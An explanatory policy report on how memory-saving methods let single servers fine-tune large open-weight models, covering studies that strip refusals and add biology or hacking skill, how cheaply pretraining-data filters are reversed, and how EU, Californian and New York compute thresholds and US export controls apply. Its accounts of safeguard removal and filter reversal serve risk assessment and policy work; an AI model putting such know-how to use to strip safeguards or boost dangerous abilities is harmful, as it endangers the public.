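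Most of the improvement seems to come from drawing out an ability the model already had. One way to check is to give the original model several attempts at each question. If it sometimes succeeds, training may only need to make it succeed more often. Before training, Pluralis's model found the right answer at least once in eight attempts on 60 percent of the questions, nearly as many as it got right in a single attempt after training. It also used search on only 22 percent of the questions at first, and on 83 percent by the end. The model seems mainly to have learned to look things up instead of answering from memory.

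The eight-attempt score rose too, from 60 to 83 percent, so the trained model could answer questions that the original had missed in all eight attempts. That might be a new skill or another result of searching more often. The scoring accepted any final answer that contained the reference answer, which could favor longer answers.

This setup doesn't work for the largest open models, because every Mac has to hold a complete copy of the model. But for a model of this size, the slowest part of reinforcement learning can run without data-center chips.

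### Fine-tuning for dangerous abilities

Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Yuan and colleagues later trained this model on a single H200. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed the model's refusals and then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, using the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

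For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on public and internal collections of questions and let it use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into a prepared system to find hidden text. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing who can't afford to train such a model from scratch.

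They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model a significant risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The extra training raised biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

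In cybersecurity, the training made hardly any difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. The model already had a lot of training in working independently, and more practice on security exercises didn't fix these weaknesses.

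OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests internally, concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially.

The assumed budget is far larger than a small run needs. At $4 per hour, a million dollars buys 250,000 hours on an H100, and eight B200s would need about 19 months to do the same work. If a team with OpenAI's tools and that kind of budget barely improved this model's cybersecurity performance, someone with one server probably would not have improved it more.

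But the study doesn't establish a firm upper limit even for this model. The training sets were small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Wallace and colleagues also didn't restore the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's pretraining data, and they say doing so might have helped more than reinforcement learning did. They didn't fine-tune the rival open models either, so the comparison understates what those models could do. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model, which it wanted to release.

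### Stronger models since 2025

Most tests of more recent open models have used them as released, without hostile fine-tuning. The security firm Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own servers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did well on tasks such as exploiting browsers and forging certificates, and that it was especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. Forkast, a news site, reports an evaluation on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Leading American models got to step 28.5 on average.

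Without hints, GPT-OSS-120B had failed in every simulated network, even after OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning. The simulations were different, so the comparison is rough, but about a year of progress in open models seems to have improved this ability more than the fine-tuning did.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, is stronger evidence that post-training can increase a dangerous ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, a model receives a program's source code and a short hint and has to exploit a recently disclosed flaw. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version of K3.1 Pro trained without special restrictions solved 90.5 percent.

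Moonshot nearly tripled the score without pretraining a new model, but this was not a small run. It used reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects, and Moonshot hasn't published how much compute that took. OpenAI's null result and Moonshot's large gain came from different base models, amounts of training and tests, so they don't show how much of such a gain a single server could reproduce. Finding out would require a study like OpenAI's on a current open model, with a budget of a few thousand dollars.

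Some misuse requires no training. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American think tank RAND, studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35 percent across six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also took past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfakes, and estimated the computing power needed to repeat each one with AI. Nearly all would run on consumer hardware, and ten V100s, a chip from 2017, would exceed the highest estimate.

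This position paper is sometimes relevant to debates about fine-tuning, but its estimates cover only running models. Puri didn't fine-tune any, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. Puri also finds that ordinary business and research uses, such as transcribing calls or predicting protein structures, need more computing than the harmful campaigns do. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate work.

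### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Small fine-tuning runs can weaken a model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that withstand further training, but *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that these safeguards weaken as training continues.

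The main alternative is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) collects evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. If the developer removes the relevant documents before pretraining, someone who later gets past the model's refusals should find little dangerous knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter checked every document for terms associated with biological threats. One version removed every document with at least two such terms, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of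 the training operations.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology related to such threats, and about as well on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing subject. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

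That is a large improvement, but the fine-tuning still takes very little compute. By the formula from the first section, training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes 1.3 × 10^19 operations, or about nine hours on one H100. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the end of those runs as the point where the lost ability returned, and estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious about whether the models had recovered, but they agree that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands.

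They expect the data to be the harder part. The researchers who compiled the documents and test questions used in these experiments reported spending more than $200,000 on them, even though they were fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. Collecting truly dangerous texts could take rare expertise. If so, no measure of chips or operations would detect the main obstacle.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, added after pretraining, reduced this problem, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

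*Deep Ignorance* may overstate how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows in the same models that rewriting some of a model's weights in an equivalent form can change how fast it learns the missing subject without changing its answers. In these runs, the rewriting reversed which of two models learned more slowly, so slow learning doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

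### How much fine-tuning it takes to undo a filter

Two studies from late 2026 measured this more directly. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out viral proteins. This filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and hardly affected the larger models' performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance but slightly worsened results on other proteins. Fine-tuning the largest model cost at most about $80.

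Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen the filter, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the pretraining data, but every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of those documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. To match the prediction error of an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed 20 times as many tokens of medical research text as one trained with filtering alone.

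| Study | Model | Subject left out | Fine-tuning to undo it | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, text | biology related to threats | about 305 million tokens, as Maiwald and colleagues read it | 9 hours |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, proteins | viral proteins | 1.4–2.4 × 10^19 operations | 12–20 hours |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1 billion, text | medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 2 seconds |
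| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1 billion, text | medicine | 2.09 million tokens | half a minute |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because matching another model's prediction error is a much easier goal than answering expert questions. The advantage of Glarou and Jaggi's method grew with model size, from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. If that continued, the method could become a serious obstacle for large models, but nobody has tested it on models close to that size.

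These experiments also give the clearest evidence that a small run can add knowledge. A filtered model was trained on little or nothing about the missing subject, so most of what it learns in fine-tuning is new. A few hours on one chip were enough to add this knowledge to a model of a few billion parameters, provided someone had already gathered the right data.

The computing time stays manageable for a much larger model. Training an adapter for Kimi K2 on 305 million tokens would take eight B200s about an hour and a half. If a model of that size needed a hundred times as much text, the run would take about six days. With 30 billion tokens, though, an adapter would probably learn less than full fine-tuning. These estimates cover only computing time. No published experiment has trained a model that large on filtered data and then tried to reverse the effect of the filtering.

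### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, Moonshot filtered material related to cyberattacks out of mid-training, which comes between pretraining and post-training, and out of reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It kept the general programming tasks. The released model solved 81 percent of the exploit tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for the version trained without this filtering.

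The removal undid only about a sixth of the rise from K3's 33.3 percent. Most of the improvement apparently came from the model getting better at programming in general, which is what Moonshot wanted. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Writing an exploit also requires reading code closely, testing ideas and correcting mistakes, and a model can learn these skills from ordinary software.

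Filtering may fail for facts too if it isn't thorough. OpenAI cut some of the biology-related training data for GPT-OSS-120B by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that cut, and found no clear loss of biological ability.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much fine-tuning it would take to recover Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing 9.5 points. The answer may matter little in practice, because another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already scores 85.7 percent on the same test, according to Moonshot.

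## What happens to laws that count training operations?

Because memory-saving methods hardly change the number of operations, a law that counts operations should treat a run on one chip the same as an identical run on hundreds. The main laws of this kind are the EU's AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both with a threshold of 10^26. Fine-tuning every weight of a model the size of Kimi K2 on a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 operations. That is far too few to bring someone who retrains another company's open-weight model under any of these laws, and it was already too few when the same run needed a large cluster.

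### The EU's threshold

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", meaning models that are about as capable as the most advanced ones and could do harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be that capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to show that the model is less capable than presumed. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold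 as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models or has an equivalent impact.

The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 training operations. The Commission generally treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it can produce language, or make images or video from text. The developer of such a model has lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data.

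The Act's count is cumulative. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the law, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pretraining, if they happen before release. The Commission also treats everything the original developer does after pretraining begins as work on the same model. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping a run at 9 × 10^24 operations and calling the rest fine-tuning.

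A very large model can still fall below a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Kimi K2 has more than a trillion parameters in total, but only 32.6 billion are active. A model with that many active parameters would reach the threshold only after training on about 51 trillion tokens.

The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). Lawmakers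 amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated in October).

### The one-third rule for modified models

The Act's duties fall on a model's "provider", the person or organization that develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or for free. Recital 97 recognizes that someone can fine-tune an existing model into a new one, but the Act doesn't define when that person becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission decided that this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses

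operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original model

Developers often keep their training totals secret, so the Commission added fixed figures for modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original number.

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model whose training operations the modifier knows or can estimate | One third of that number |
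| With systemic risk, number unknown | One third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Without systemic risk, number unknown | One third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 |

Anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. For other models, the duties cover only the modification, so the new provider must document the changes and the added training data but not the whole model.

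The fine-tuning run of 2 × 10^20 operations is about 1/17,000 of 3.3 × 10^24. Eight B200s at 40 percent utilization would need more than 14 years to reach 3.3 × 10^24. Even if the original model had no systemic risk, the run would be only 1/170 of the lower fixed threshold. The same server could reach that threshold in a little under two months.

For ordinary fine-tuning, the rule can also be stated in tokens. Operations per token depend on the model's size in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the size cancels out and a modifier reaches the threshold by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion, or 50,000 times the 100 million in the earlier fine-tuning example. For O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, it is more than 180 billion, about 600 times the number that Maiwald and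 colleagues thought had undone the filter.

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally. As a result, a small server can cross it most easily with the least capable models. One of the Commission's examples has 1.5 billion parameters and took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations to train. A server with eight B200s could do a third of that in about three months. The same server could change a far more capable model in an afternoon and stay far below the threshold.

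The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which would trigger the presumption of systemic risk if one company had done all the work. But the second company added less than a third of the original model's operations, so by the Commission's criterion it isn't a provider. A model could reach about 1.3 × 10^25 operations this way.

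These rules generally don't apply to someone who retrains a model purely for personal use, however many operations it takes, because they haven't put the model on the market. The Commission does consider internal uses covered if they are essential to serving customers or affect the rights of people in the EU.

The one-third figure is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, so the European Commission could in principle argue that a run met it by removing a powerful model's safeguards, even if the run used little compute. This seems unlikely in practice, because the Commission tells developers on a page of answers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training operations.

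### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer applies to an earlier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also treats the count as cumulative.

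The law separately defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. Someone who downloads a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^20 has a frontier model but isn't a frontier developer, because their own training used 1/500,000 of the threshold.

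The wording is somewhat ambiguous about whether the original company's operations count toward the modifier's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the cumulative count. But if they did count, a student who fine-tuned a frontier model for an hour would become a frontier developer, which would conflict with the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

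Frontier developers must publish basic information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to create a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The plan for an open-weight model above the threshold should probably cover foreseeable fine-tuning by outsiders, since the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification. The outsiders themselves would have no duties.

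Perhaps few open-weight models are large enough for that to matter. A model with 55 billion active parameters, like Amazon's Ergo, would need about 300 trillion tokens of ordinary training to reach 10^26 operations.

According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), SB 53 was still law in California in mid-November 2026, and a US Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it and left out models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

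New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines frontier models and frontier developers as SB 53 does, so both laws treat someone who fine-tunes another company's model the same way.

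The original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from a frontier model. Distillation means training a new, usually smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed both the cost requirement and the distillation clause.

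California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered anyone who fine-tuned an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The example run uses 1/150,000 of that number.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
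| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Does the developer's own fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whose operations decide whether a modifier has duties? | The modifier's, compared with the original developer's | The modifier's | The modifier's |
| Threshold for fine-tuning someone else's model | One third of the original, or a fixed figure | 10^26 | 10^26 |
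| Share of it used by the example run | 1/17,000 of the higher fixed figure | 1/500,000 | 1/500,000 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Two ways to count a run

The definitions in the two state laws don't explain how to count operations. The European Commission gives instructions in an annex to its guidelines and lets developers choose their method. They can count from the model's structure, with the usual formula of six operations per parameter for each token if the model is large and dense, or they can count from chip time:

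operations = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Gradient checkpointing can make the two results differ by a third. The structural formula leaves out the recomputation, but the chips still perform it.

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, using 4,096 H100s for 80 days with full checkpointing. The chips perform operations at 40 percent of their peak speed. A quarter of those operations are recomputation, so the chips do useful work at only 30 percent of their peak speed.

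| Method | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 6 × 70 billion × 20 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, without recomputation | 4,096 chips × 80 days × 990 trillion per second × 30% | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Chip time, with recomputation | 4,096 chips × 80 days × 990 trillion per second × 40% | 1.12 × 10^25 |

Only the last figure is above the EU threshold. The annex lists "recomputation of activations to save memory" among the operations that developers need not count, so this developer can report 8.4 × 10^24 and stay below the threshold.

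However, the annex doesn't specify whether utilization in the chip-time formula should include repeated operations, and engineers measure it both ways. The speeds that Yuan and colleagues reported for MegaTrain, for example, leave them out. A developer who takes utilization from a tool that measures all the chips' activity has to subtract the recomputation. Forgetting to do so would turn 8.4 × 10^24 operations into 1.12 × 10^25. That error is 25 percent of the reported figure, which is within the 30 percent the Commission allows.

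Offloading adds no operations, but it makes estimates from chip time less reliable, because the chip may spend most of its time waiting for data. In the earlier example of one H200 training every weight of Kimi K2 from disk, the run takes 24 to 66 days and utilization is about 4 to 10 percent. Assuming 50 percent utilization, as the annex does in its examples, would overstate the operations by a factor of 5 to 14. Even the highest estimate would be less than a thousandth of 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

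### Adapters, low precision and generated data

Adapter training takes about four operations per weight for each token instead of six. The annex's general structural method would give this lower number because it multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each. Someone using adapters to modify the model trained on 15 trillion tokens could then train on 7.5 trillion tokens, instead of 5 trillion, before reaching the one-third threshold.

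The rank-16 adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model has 0.27 billion weights, and counting only those in the formula would give about 170 times too few operations. The annex avoids this error by defining the formula's parameters as all those in the model. For a mixture of experts, counting all the parameters instead of only the active ones would overstate the operations, by a factor of 32 for Kimi K2. The Commission recommends the formula only for dense models.

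Quantization doesn't change the count, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Under TPP, the export-control measure, an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

When a developer calculates operations from chip time, the total depends on the numerical precision assumed. Entering an H100's 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run, with the same percentage of utilization, would halve the reported total. The laws also differ slightly, in that California and New York count integer operations while Article 51 of the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. A developer who trained with integer arithmetic could argue that those operations don't count toward the EU threshold.

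For models with systemic risk, the Commission generally wants developers to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps ten, the operations for all 100 count. The same reasoning should cover the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Including them would raise the count from about six operations per weight for each token to as many as ten. For models without systemic risk, only computation that contributes directly to updating the weights counts. When a smaller model is distilled from a stronger one, the Commission also leaves out the operations used to train the stronger model, so a developer can benefit from a very large training run without counting it toward the smaller model's total.

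### Is fine-tuning a loophole?

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argued that developers could use fine-tuning to avoid compute thresholds. They were mainly concerned with the 2023 US executive order, which was still in force when they wrote and didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations.

If a developer has a model just below the threshold, training a better one from scratch would cross it and bring reporting duties. The developer could instead continue training the old model on general data and call this fine-tuning. If the law counted each run separately, neither would cross the threshold, even if together they did. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tune it with 2 × 10^25 without having to report it.

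Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want regulators to count all fine-tuning, because it is cheap and very common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to follow. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it takes more than 15 percent as many operations as the original training, whether in one run or several.

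They got this figure from the 2022 study of how best to divide operations between model size and data. In that study, prediction error varied by about 1 percent by chance, so they treated a 2 percent fall as the smallest reliable improvement. Error falls roughly in proportion to operations raised to the power of −0.15. The increase needed for a 2 percent fall is therefore

(1 ÷ 0.98)^(1 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.144

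or 14.4 percent, which they rounded up to 15. They estimated that fine-tuning on this scale would cost more than $15 million for a model at the US threshold, so the rule would affect only large organizations.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have since closed this loophole for a single developer by counting its fine-tuning together with the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the EU Act probably did too, though they weren't sure whether it counted every small run.

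The 15 percent rule would not cover the fine-tuning that memory-saving methods make easier. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the rule would start to apply at 1.5 × 10^24 operations, about 7,500 times as many as the example run used. Pistillo and Villalobos intended this limit to separate disguised retraining from ordinary fine-tuning.

The formula behind the 15 percent is also a poor guide to targeted fine-tuning, because it describes how average prediction error falls with more pretraining on general text. Applied to the example run, it predicts an improvement of about 0.0003 percent. Yet small runs can remove a model's refusals or greatly improve it on one subject, as the previous section showed. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge such exceptions and mention a method that drastically improved performance on particular tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original operations.

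They also proposed remedies for related loopholes, including distillation. One would regulate the smaller model whenever the stronger one is above the threshold. New York, by contrast, removed its distillation clause.

The European Commission set its threshold for modifiers high so that most people who fine-tune models would have no new duties. It acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and says the rule is mainly meant for the future, when modifiers may use more. The Commission reasons that a developer assessing its own model can't reasonably foresee the risks from such a large modification by someone else. This implies that the original developer should consider smaller modifications in its risk assessment.

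That is a reasonable way to spare thousands of small companies from paperwork. It works less well for open-weight models, because the original developer can't take back the weights or see what people do with them. If the original model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations and the Commission hasn't designated it, its developer doesn't have to assess systemic risk either, so nobody has a duty to consider what a small fine-tuning run might add.

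### How much of the gap comes from saving memory?

The billion-token fine-tune of Kimi K2 would take one H100 about 140 hours if memory were no obstacle, which would cost roughly $560 at $4 per hour. Without memory-saving methods, the training state needs at least 156 H100s. That many chips would finish the arithmetic in under an hour, so the cost would be about the same, apart from setup time and the extra chips needed for activations. Anyone able to rent that many chips could already do this run without coming near a compute threshold.

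Adapters, checkpointing and offloading change the number of operations by at most a third. The fine-tuning run would have to be about 17,000 times larger to reach the EU's higher fixed threshold for modifiers, because fine-tuning uses so few tokens.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold to cover small fine-tuning runs, for example to 10^20 operations, but memory-saving methods make a lower limit much harder to enforce. When such a run on a large model needed 156 chips, the authorities might have enforced the limit through the few companies that own clusters of that size. With an adapter and offloading, a single H100 can do 10^20 operations in about three days of arithmetic, and a gaming card could do them in about six weeks. The authorities would have to find runs on privately owned machines, and a great many businesses and researchers would have to report routine work.

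## What happens to export controls and cloud customer checks?

US export controls apply to each advanced chip, so they cover even a single server that could retrain a large model. The limit on renting chips is much higher. Since November 19, 2026, a foreign data center has needed a license to supply Chinese companies with more computing capacity than about 758 H100s provide. None of the fine-tuning runs described so far needs that much, with or without memory-saving methods. Customer checks could cover smaller rentals, but a provider that rents out one server for an afternoon learns little about what the customer does with it.

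### How the US rates a single chip

The US first restricted AI chips for China in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the limits a year later. The revised limits use total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. Without the density measure, a manufacturer could sell several small chips that each stay below the TPP limit and together do the work of a large one.

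A data-center chip needs a license for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Weaker data-center chips face lower limits, which start at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt.

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay just under all of these limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9. But it has more memory than an H100 and faster memory.

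| Chip | TPP | Accelerator memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (gaming card) | 2,300 | 24 GB | 940 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s |
| B200 | 36,000 | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s |

Nine H20s can hold the 840 GB training state of the 70-billion-parameter model, though with little room for activations. Their combined TPP is about 21,000, an eighth of the total for the eleven H100s needed for the same job. At 40 percent utilization, the H20s would fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens in about 22 hours. Chips that met the 2023 limits could therefore already do this run without offloading anything from accelerator memory.

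The US has since added limits on memory speed. In April 2025, the government told NVIDIA it needed a license to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule mentioned earlier, made it easier to get a license for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, and the B200 meets neither.

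A third limit applies to memory sold separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips. The limit is based on a stack's speed per square millimeter and doesn't cover memory that the manufacturer has already packaged with a processor.

None of these limits depends on a chip's memory capacity, and no comparable limit covers the ordinary server memory used for offloading. Limiting accelerator memory speed slows text generation but makes little difference to offloaded training, whose speed depends mostly on host memory or the disk. The January policy made it easier to sell China chips including the H200, which Yuan and colleagues used to train a 120-billion-parameter model.

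Controls on individual chips still cover exports of small machines. A company needs a license to ship one server with eight B200s to China, just as it would for a thousand servers. Memory-saving methods don't change that, but they make each server that gets through more useful, and some do get through. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is a large gap between the servers Taiwan reports sending to China and those China reports receiving from Taiwan. The trade category includes ordinary servers, and trade figures often disagree, but the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000. That is roughly the price of one server with eight AI chips, the size of machine Orbit trains on.

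### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could legally rent them abroad. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

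The Trump administration had already narrowed the opening somewhat. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would require licenses for chips going to companies headquartered in China, even if their offices were elsewhere. But the guidance did not make data centers stop using chips they already had, and it did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips from foreign owners.

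The new rule covers such rentals, although it still regulates the chips and not the rental itself. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable.

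Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP at one data center or across several linked ones. Data centers are linked if their owner has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Otherwise, they count separately. Counting linked data centers together avoids a weakness of the 2023 executive order, which defined a large cluster by the hardware in a single building complex.

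The obligation also continues after the sale. If a data center bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator then needs a license. The rule also covers servers built by foreign manufacturers. Export law normally exempts foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here.

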